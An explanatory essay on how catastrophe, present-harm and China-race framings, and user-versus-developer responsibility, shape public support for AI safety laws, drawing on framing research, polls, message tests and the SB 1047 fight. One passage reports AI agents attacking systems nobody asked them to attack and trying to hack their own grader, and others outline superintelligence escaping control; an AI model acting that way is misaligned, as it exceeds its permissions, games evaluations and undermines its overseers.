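# How the framing of risk and responsibility affects public support for AI safety requirements

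## What a frame is and how its effect on public support is measured

Legislators in many countries are deciding what companies must do before and after they release powerful AI systems. Campaigners on all sides want public support, and they describe the same technology in very different ways. Some warn that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or slip out of human control. Others point to harms that people can already see, such as biased hiring decisions or chatbots that hurt children. Opponents of strict rules often say that the real danger is losing to China. People also disagree about whether the user or the company that built an AI system should answer for the harm it does.

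A frame is a way of presenting an issue. The evidence on whether frames change how many people support safety rules ranges from careful experiments to message tests that campaigners ran for their own use.

In this debate, a safety requirement is a legal duty on the developer of an AI system. A law could require the developer to test a new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or to let outside auditors examine the model and the company's precautions. It could also set a deadline, such as 15 days, for reporting a serious incident to a government agency. A company's voluntary promise to do these things is not a safety requirement, and neither is a law that punishes users for making deepfakes. This distinction matters when interpreting surveys because many questions are about "regulating AI" in general, and a respondent who says yes may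 be thinking of copyright.

### Emphasis and equivalence

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) tried to define a term that several disciplines had been using loosely. He wrote that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what to do about it. His example is American news coverage during the cold war. Journalists using the cold war frame treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems and attributed them to communist rebels. They condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side. What such coverage leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader, since people bring their own beliefs to what they read. Counting frames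 in speeches and newspapers therefore cannot show whether they influence people.

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of frame. An equivalence frame puts the same fact in different words, as when the same minced beef is labelled "80% lean" or "20% fat". An emphasis frame draws attention to one consideration over another, so two people can frame an issue differently and both be right without making the same point. For example, a town councillor might present a new cycle lane as a way to keep children safe on the way to school, while a shopkeeper presents it as the loss of twelve parking spaces.

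Equivalence frames can have large effects. Entman recounts the best-known case, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that 200 people would live under the first programme, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but 22 percent chose it when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

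The frames in the argument over AI are almost all emphasis frames. "AI could end humanity" and "AI is taking entry-level jobs", for example, are different claims with different evidence behind them. Most experiments on political framing also use emphasis frames; Brugman puts the share at about nine in ten. Someone who changes their answer after reading about extinction may have learned something, or given weight to a consideration they had overlooked, rather than just reacted to the wording. Some communication scholars want to stop studying emphasis frames because it is so hard to separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the new content. Others reply that politicians and journalists do much more than restate identical facts, so experiments on equivalence alone would miss much of real politics. Even "equivalent" wordings carry extra information. A speaker who says that two-thirds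 of voters back a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, has hinted at their own view.

### The danger and the culprit

The two parts of Entman's definition that matter most for AI are the description of the problem, which here means the danger, and the diagnosis of its cause, which assigns blame. People's beliefs about the danger do not determine whom they hold responsible. Someone may believe that AI could help a terrorist kill thousands and still think the law should target the terrorist, while someone who expects only modest harm may still want the developer to pay for it. A text that makes people more afraid therefore does not necessarily make them more supportive of duties on developers, so researchers have to measure fear and support separately. Frames that assign responsibility for causing or solving a problem are common in political debate, and Shanto Iyengar's work on television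 news and blame is the classic research on them.

Older research on risk perception also gives reason to expect that the description of a danger matters. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Expected deaths were a poor predictor of how risky a technology seemed. Two groups of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, predicted it much better. As Slovic and colleagues later defined it, a dreaded hazard feels uncontrollable, can kill many people at once and provokes a gut reaction. An unfamiliar hazard is new, has delayed or invisible effects, and is not yet well understood by scientists. Slovic brought this research to a wider audience in *Perception of risk* (1987), arguing that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not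 understand how the public thinks about hazards.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the hazards had barely changed in 35 years and dread had become more influential, though the sample was small. Respondents gave the least risky item on their list a 10 and scored the rest against it. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although car crashes kill and injure far more people every year.

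The catastrophe frame presents AI as new, uncontrollable and able to kill a great many people at once, which covers nearly every quality on Slovic's list. We might therefore expect this frame to make AI seem riskier than a story about hiring software does. Slovic did not test this prediction, because his respondents compared different hazards, not different descriptions of the same hazard. A person can also find a technology frightening without supporting any particular law about it.

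### Polls and survey experiments

An ordinary poll asks everyone in a sample the same questions. A good one gives the share of a population that picks a particular answer to a particular wording at the time of the poll. This is useful to know, but narrower than what most headlines claim. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

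The same survey question can support very different headlines. In a British government survey, 28 percent of adults said that AI had more risks than benefits, 14 percent said that it had more benefits than risks, and 43 percent thought that the risks and benefits were equal. A headline could accurately report that only 28 percent were pessimistic, that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, or that the largest group thought the risks and benefits were equal. Many AI surveys also use weak samples. Of 112 that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18 percent used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, while 43 percent used online samples with no quotas or adjustments.

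Polls are poor evidence of framing effects. Suppose one firm mentions extinction and finds 70 percent support for mandatory testing in March, and another mentions jobs and finds 60 percent in June. The gap could come from the wording, the samples or an event between the two polls. Correlations within a single poll don't show what causes what. In a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated. Fear of AI may lead people to support regulation, or people who already favor regulation may be more likely to see AI as a risk.

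A survey experiment addresses these rival explanations by randomly assigning people to read different texts. This makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text is the likely cause. A control group reads nothing, or something unrelated, and its answers are used to measure support without the frame.

In the survey experiment *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material, and then answered again. Four packets differed in the kind of AI system they covered and in whether the text described it in human terms. The researchers added a fifth packet, which they labelled "Doomsday", with articles on severe, large-scale dangers, to check whether a single reading session could detectably shift opinion at all. Without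 such a check, a finding of no effect could mean either that the frame is weak or that the experiment is not sensitive enough to detect its effect.

Most survey experiments record answers minutes after people read a text the researchers gave them, and the effects they measure may fade.

### Reading a 7-point effect

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign 500 people to read a text with frame A and another 500 to read a text with frame B, then ask everyone whether they support mandatory testing of AI models before release. In group A, 310 people (62 percent) support it, compared with 275 (55 percent) in group B. The framing effect is the difference between these percentages, 7 percentage points.

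Another thousand people would have given slightly different numbers. The standard error describes how much the difference would typically vary from one such sample to the next:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{500} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 6 points, either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1 point to about 13. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval narrowly excludes zero, but the result is compatible with effects of both 1 point and 13, which a campaigner would treat very differently.

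Comparing the two frames also doesn't show whether A raised support, B lowered it, or both. Suppose that a control group of 500 had read no text, and that 60 percent of them supported testing. The best guess would then be that frame A added 2 points and frame B took away 5, though neither of those smaller differences would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

With only 100 people per group and the same true effect of 7 points, the interval widens to almost 14 points either side. A study that observed a 7-point effect would report a range from about −7 to 21, which is consistent with no effect. Studies of that size would detect the effect only about one time in six. Even with 500 people per group, the chance is only about 60 percent. Reaching the conventional target of 80 percent takes roughly 775 people per group, or more than 4,000 if the true effect is 3 points.

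So a small study that finds "no significant effect" is often weak evidence that framing had no effect. Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overstate it. With 100 people per group, an observed gap has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, so any study that detects this 7-point effect will report it at around double its true size or more.

### Conjoint experiments and MaxDiff

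Safety rules come in packages, and a simple survey experiment on a whole package cannot isolate the part that people liked. To address this problem, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, argued for conjoint experiments, which political scientists then rarely used. Respondents in these experiments evaluate packages whose features vary at random, often by choosing between two at a time. The random variation lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately.

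Lundgren and Tallberg did this with AI rules. Each proposal had an aim (innovation or safety), an authority (government or the firms themselves) and a level (national or international). Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, roughly four times the gap on either of the other features. Since half of all proposals win in a choice between two, respondents chose safety-first proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44 percent. These averages mix how many people prefer safety with how strongly that preference guides their choices, so they do not show that 56 percent of people put safety first. The 12-point gap is also not a framing effect, because the content of the rule varied while the introduction to each set of choices was a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. To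 test a frame with this instrument, researchers would have to vary the introduction at random as well.

Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) is a way to rank messages in which people see a few at a time and pick the best and the worst. The main caution in reading the results is that a message can rank low and still have support. Respondents also rated the proposals on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint.

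*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

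This ranking does not show that reading any of the messages changes anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues describe no control group, and each score is relative to the other messages in the test. The ranking might look the same whether all 18 messages raised support for safety rules by ten points or none raised it at all. The bottom message could even persuade more people than the top one, because respondents judged which messages seemed compelling, and people can misjudge what persuades them. With three messages per theme, one unusual message can also strongly affect a theme's score. A first-person message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme; without it, respondents picked the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst.

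Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but the MaxDiff test cannot establish this. They aimed to raise the salience of AI, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues. A ranking is useful to a campaigner with room for only one sentence on a leaflet, and by readers' own judgement that sentence should be about jobs. To learn whether the leaflet increases support for a testing law, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone about the law.

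## Three accounts of the danger: catastrophe, harm already here, and losing to China

People who want the same AI testing law can disagree about how to argue for it. Some would lead with extinction because it is the worst possible outcome. Others think talking about extinction is a tactical mistake, or free advertising for AI companies. Many opponents of the law would warn about losing to China instead. Whether a description of the danger wins votes is a separate question from whether it is well supported, and a campaigner could have good reasons to use one that persuades fewer people.

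### Catastrophe

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the danger of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bill Gates, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how American media present AI, notes that some signers may only have meant that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. Headlines, however, implied that credible experts thought human extinction might be near.

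The signers did not propose any law. Someone could have signed because they wanted a treaty, more research or just a more serious conversation, so a signature is weak evidence that they wanted safety requirements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their thesis, and "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. According to Morris's summary, such a system would develop its own goals, could defeat the humans who stood in its way, and would be too complex for them to control. Morris describes the book's estimate of the probability of doom as nearly 100 percent.

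The step about goals depends on how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model does well on its training tasks, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from those numbers what its goals are. If a model with slightly wrong goals were powerful enough to resist correction, its makers would not get a second attempt. Morris, a critic of the book, objects that it relies on thought experiments and that such stories lead the public to overestimate very unlikely events. The objection has some force, though it's hard to see what other kind of argument anyone could offer about an event that can happen only once.

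In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers made a more specific case when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the results. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

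Their joint statement does not mention extinction, but some signers were blunter in their attached personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordination. The joint request was modest, since a government could build the tools for a slowdown and never use them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who had signed both statements, gave two reasons for now wanting an actual slowdown. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that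 within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Most people would call that a catastrophe, though it is far less severe than extinction, and the catastrophe frame now covers both.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the whole industry. Of the documents described here, this is the first that a legislator could start turning into safety requirements.

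On the catastrophe account, a catastrophic danger justifies stricter rules than other dangers because the harm might be impossible to repair. When an ordinary product fails, regulators can investigate, courts can award compensation and the company can fix the fault. After an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, those remedies might no longer be available. Protection would have to come before release, through testing models and sometimes holding them back. A biased hiring tool can do serious harm, but people can discover and correct it. On this view, lawmakers who thought only about such tools would have little reason to give anyone the power to stop a release.

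The slow pace of lawmaking adds to the case for acting early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A legislature that waits for the first disaster may not pass a bill before the second.

Another argument for warning people about extinction rests on consent. People cannot agree to run a risk that nobody has told them about. A campaign that talked only about jobs might win its law and still leave voters ignorant of the danger that most worried its organisers. Amodei comes close to this argument in the September essay, where he writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. The argument would hold even if warnings about extinction reduced support for safety rules.

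People who use the catastrophe frame disagree about how bad things are and what to do. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei complained in January that "doomerism" had often used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, but he also warned that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In November he wrote that the size of the risk depends on choices and that good ones can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

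Others in the same camp want to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After the November essay he revised that to 85, because Anthropic had promised only to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. In what he considered an optimistic case, six more generations of models would separate the takeoff of self-improvement from a critical level of ability, and the waits would total 84 days.

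### Harm already here

Two groups want the public to hear about present harm instead of extinction. One thinks talk of extinction is misleading, and the other thinks the danger is real but expects that warning about it won't persuade people.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are among the most persistent critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In an August 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, they contrasted what they consider an imagined threat to humanity with harms from AI products already on sale, pointing to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They think people who promise AI will save the world and people who warn it will end the world both promote the product by describing it as far more powerful than it is.

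A *Nature* editorial had made a similar case in June 2023, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called extinction narratives fearmongering and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

The distraction argument makes one claim about attention and another about motives. The first is that journalists and lawmakers have limited time, so a hearing on rogue superintelligence replaces one on facial recognition. Morris made a version of this claim in 2026, worrying that extreme scenarios would distract the public from what AI may do to their health, relationships and education. Morris accepts that researchers and policymakers should plan for remote catastrophes, but thinks that publicizing them confuses everyone else. This position conflicts directly with the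 argument from consent. Morris also warns of violence, citing a person who attacked Altman's home and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters in early 2026. Researchers have since tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harm.

The claim by *Nature*'s editors that executives warn of catastrophe to avoid regulation looks weaker than it did in 2023. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. The companies could still be asking for rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that competition was pushing the industry towards the worst outcomes, but he objected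 to letting the industry police itself. His objection supports strong rules from outside without giving a reason to dismiss the danger.

The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*'s editors directly in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is a slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price puts the rule in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. A precaution that would remove a risk is worth taking when

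$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the disaster, $L$ is the loss it would cause and $C$ is the cost of the precaution. The bar that the probability has to clear is $C/L$, which falls as the loss grows. For a loss of 8 billion lives, a probability of one in 10 million still amounts to 800 expected deaths. Price suggests roughly that probability as an upper limit for a technology that could wipe out humanity. He borrowed it from commercial aviation, with about 100,000 flights a day and an assumed three serious accidents a year.

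Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company Thiokol warned that cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price concludes that anyone who dismisses a warning should first ask whether they are certain enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Since wrongly dismissing an extinction risk does far more harm than worrying needlessly, he thinks the heavier burden of proof falls on those who dismiss it. Price argued that *Nature*'s editors had nothing like the expertise to overrule AI scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and he called their tone little short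 of reckless.

This is a good reply to the charge that extinction is too speculative to discuss, but a weaker reply to the claim about attention. Price asks why we should not care about both kinds of risk, and points out that any competent regulator will have to deal with both. Newspapers and parliaments may still find it hard to attend to both.

Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. This protects Russell, a professor, more than it protects a chief executive with shares to sell, whose financial interest bears more directly on credibility.

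Anyone who can describe a large enough loss can also use the rule. Price considers a version of this problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous disaster would be enough reason to forbid almost everything. He answers that we have to rely on experts, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Morris reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, has given figures of 10, 20 and even 50 percent. These are personal judgements, not measured frequencies, but dividing even the lowest by a thousand leaves 1 in 10,000, which is still a thousand times Price's limit.

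The Seismic Foundation, whose message test put jobs and children first, belongs to the other group. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction and think logic and expert opinion support the warning, but they don't expect it to recruit many people. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so a slogan about everyone dying may catch attention and then provoke rejection. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of self-improving AI feel unrealistic. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas any parent can imagine a lonely child confiding in a chatbot.

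Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of Adam Raine, an American teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. They note that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press covered such deaths in August 2025. People tend to judge an event as more common when they can easily think of an example, a tendency called the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues propose using this tendency, but acknowledge that it can make these deaths seem more common than they are.

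They also address a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that alarmed many Americans about a danger most of them had never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not so remote, since viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This may be right, but such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. The psychological findings they cite come mostly from other subjects, such as advertising and conversations about cancer care, so their prediction about AI needs to be tested separately.

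If the strategy works and millions of people start to demand action on AI and jobs, Trippenbach and colleagues expect this to create demand for rules that also reduce the extreme risks. But a legislature could respond with only retraining grants and an age limit for chatbots, neither of which would require a developer to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The strategy is also hard to reconcile with the argument from consent, because the public would be supporting rules against a danger that the campaign had chosen not to emphasise.

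### Losing to China

American fears of an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's history *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Technology companies soon made use of the plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

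In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for much more public spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. The view then took hold in Washington that the first country to build AI that matched humans across most tasks might gain a permanent lead.

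In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used competition with China to argue against safety regulation. He wrote that the greatest single risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. He argued that the Chinese government sees AI as a way to control its population, and that the West should adopt Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy of "We win, they lose."

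Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made the same appeal on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. He bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", and included a link to a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that whichever country puts new technology to military use fastest and most effectively will win.

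The strongest part of this case is that delay is itself risky. If an American safety requirement holds back American developers by six months, Chinese developers have six more months to catch up, and the dangerous system may get built anyway, by companies answerable to a government that voters cannot remove. A rule could therefore make every American model safer and still leave the world in more danger. Delay also does harm unrelated to China. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

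Many people who fear catastrophe accept much of this. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. But even he would resume development if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, though as slowly as possible without losing.

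The race frame has supported different policies. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping chips from China, and the Trump administration used it to justify removing rules at home and selling American technology abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek proved Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. To Sacks, winning meant the world would run on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI systems that used American chips to ones that used Chinese chips. In 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the race itself as a safety issue, writing that the real threat was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

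The administration responded coolly when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described Trump as entirely committed to AI and uninterested in warnings of disaster. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the executives' appeals met political intransigence.

Sacks, who by then chaired Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he rejected their request for an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them form a cartel, and opposed any system of government approval for new models. He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political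 ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that a few days later, Sacks suggested someone had orchestrated the Anthropic researcher's resignation that set off the latest alarm.

These objections would apply even if China had no AI industry. Like *Nature*'s editors, Sacks suspects that companies warn of doom for their own benefit, but he thinks they want regulation that protects them from competitors, while the editors thought they wanted to escape regulation. These motives can't both be the main explanation for the same warnings.

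The administration accepted some precautions, and Trump's tone shifted over the autumn. By November, Amodei had welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that called for steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside the companies.

Critics of the race frame reply that it serves the firms that use it. *US-China AI Race* (2023), by the research organisation AI Now Institute, documents how companies invoked China to oppose competition law and privacy rules long before anyone proposed safety tests for AI. A press photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing, which included the line that a break-up of Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former defence and intelligence officials warned that competition bills would endanger national security, and *Politico* later found that all twelve had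 ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. Meanwhile China was tightening its own competition and data protection rules, which contradicts the claim that Chinese firms face no regulation.

The same argument has since appeared in campaigns against safety requirements. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models before release. Transformer reports that Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website telling Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, and cited the race as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data and build data centres faster.

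A company's interest in an argument is a reason to check the argument, but does not make the conclusion false. Transformer itself discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks. Disqualifying sources for their funding or financial interests would leave very few people able to take part in this debate.

A better reply is that China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Transformer points out that the country's main AI strategy aims to spread practical applications through industry and doesn't mention superintelligence or human-level general AI. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one national project, which a serious attempt would probably require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek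 and Alibaba, have said they want to build such systems, and the government could change its plans. Talk of a race may encourage it to do so. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, attended a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published a plan that opened with a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

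### The facts in dispute

The three accounts could all be true. AI could be discriminating against job applicants today, decide a war within a few years and become impossible to control in five years. But the accounts' supporters disagree about several factual questions.

These writers disagree most about how powerful AI will become and whether its makers can control it. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and Bender and Hanna think the companies are exaggerating what their products can do. People can also agree on what happened and draw different conclusions. Amodei sees the swarm that attacked systems without being told to as a small version of a future disaster. A critic of the companies could call it ordinary software negligence that existing law should punish.

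People also disagree about whether concern for one danger reduces concern for another. Those who make the distraction argument assume that it does. Trippenbach and colleagues hope instead that worry about jobs will carry over into support for rules against catastrophe. Price doesn't need either assumption, because he thinks the same institutions have to handle both dangers.

The participants disagree about whether China's government is racing at all, how far behind Chinese companies are, and whether China would slow down if the United States did. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei thinks such an agreement is worth pursuing but warns that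 it would be hard to verify.

They also disagree about how much delay safety requirements would cause, which depends on the requirement. The race argument is weak against a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, since reporting need not delay any release, but much stronger against a long pause that binds only American companies.

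## Who should answer for harm: the case for users and the case for developers

Some opponents of safety requirements think the law should deal with the people who use AI to do harm and mostly leave alone the companies that build it. Supporters of requirements usually place responsibility on the developer first.

"Responsible" can mean that a developer must prevent harm, such as by testing a model before release, or that it must answer for harm afterwards, usually by paying damages. People often want one without the other. David Sacks, for example, trusted product liability but opposed government approval. If a pollster asked whether developers should be "held responsible", Sacks might give the same answer as campaigners whose laws he wants to stop.

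### "Regulate use, not development"

The slogan is closely associated with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), by the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, set out the standard version. It pointed out that no single law governs how to build a computer, yet someone who commits a crime with a computer is still liable. If a man attacks someone with a hammer, a court punishes the man, and lawmakers do not write a separate code for making hammers.

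One argument for holding users responsible is that developers can't list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. The same model can write a wedding speech, find a bug in a payroll program or draft a message that tricks a pensioner into sending money, and a harmful request may look exactly like an innocent one. *How Should AI Be Regulated*, an a16z podcast episode with the firm's Martin Casado, argues that nobody in the early days of the internet could have foreseen how people would misuse social media. It also argues that a rule on development has to define the system it covers, and that past definitions of AI now look silly because the technology keeps changing.

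Perault thinks existing law covers most of the harm. Fraud, discrimination and sharing intimate images without consent are illegal whatever tool the offender uses, and a rule about training models would not make a fraudster more liable. He would rather give prosecutors technical training and enough money to bring cases.

Compliance also costs money. A large company can afford dozens of lawyers and engineers for the work, but a start-up can't, so a rule aimed at the biggest developers could protect them from competitors. Developers of open models publish the trained model for anyone to run and alter, and they cannot monitor or withdraw it afterward. If they had to answer for everything strangers did with it, they might sensibly stop publishing, and universities and small firms would lose a free tool. a16z invests in start-ups that depend on such tools, so it has a stake in the argument and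 some knowledge of the costs.

Who is held responsible also matters to honest users. A developer that must pay for the worst thing any customer does will treat every customer as a suspect. A nurse who asks which medicines are dangerous to combine could be refused because a poisoner might ask the same question.

Perault's history is selective. Governments regulate how companies make aircraft, medicines and explosives without waiting for someone to misuse them. Car makers and tobacco companies also once put responsibility on the people who used their products. Punishing the offender works best when the police can find him, he has something to lose and the harm is small enough for a court to deal with. A hammer attack usually meets these conditions, but an attack with an engineered virus might meet none of them. Whether a model is more like a hammer or an explosive depends on how much damage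 one person can do with it, so this dispute comes back to the disagreement about danger.

a16z's own programme, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, is less absolute than the slogan. It begins with punishing harmful uses, but its nine points also include protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency. The federal government would lead on AI development, and each state would police harmful uses within its borders. That division would leave much less room for state laws like those California and New York have passed.

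### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

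The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known technical objection to the bill. He argued that safety is a property of the application, because nobody can build an electric motor that works in a blender or a dialysis machine but can't be used in a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that the bill would hurt open models and the academics who rely on them.

Hardly any start-up spends $100 million training one model, so the text gave little support to the usual complaint that the bill would burden small firms. The stronger version of the complaint concerned start-ups that build on other companies' open models. Under the final bill, someone who adapted an open model became responsible for the new version only after spending at least $10 million on the adaptation. Below that amount, the original developer kept its duties. A company like Meta, which published its models, could reasonably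 have thought the bill made it answer for other people's decisions.

Supporters answered that the duty was only to take reasonable care against extreme harm, and that developers had already publicly promised to do much of this. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, while OpenAI opposed it. After amendments softened it, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

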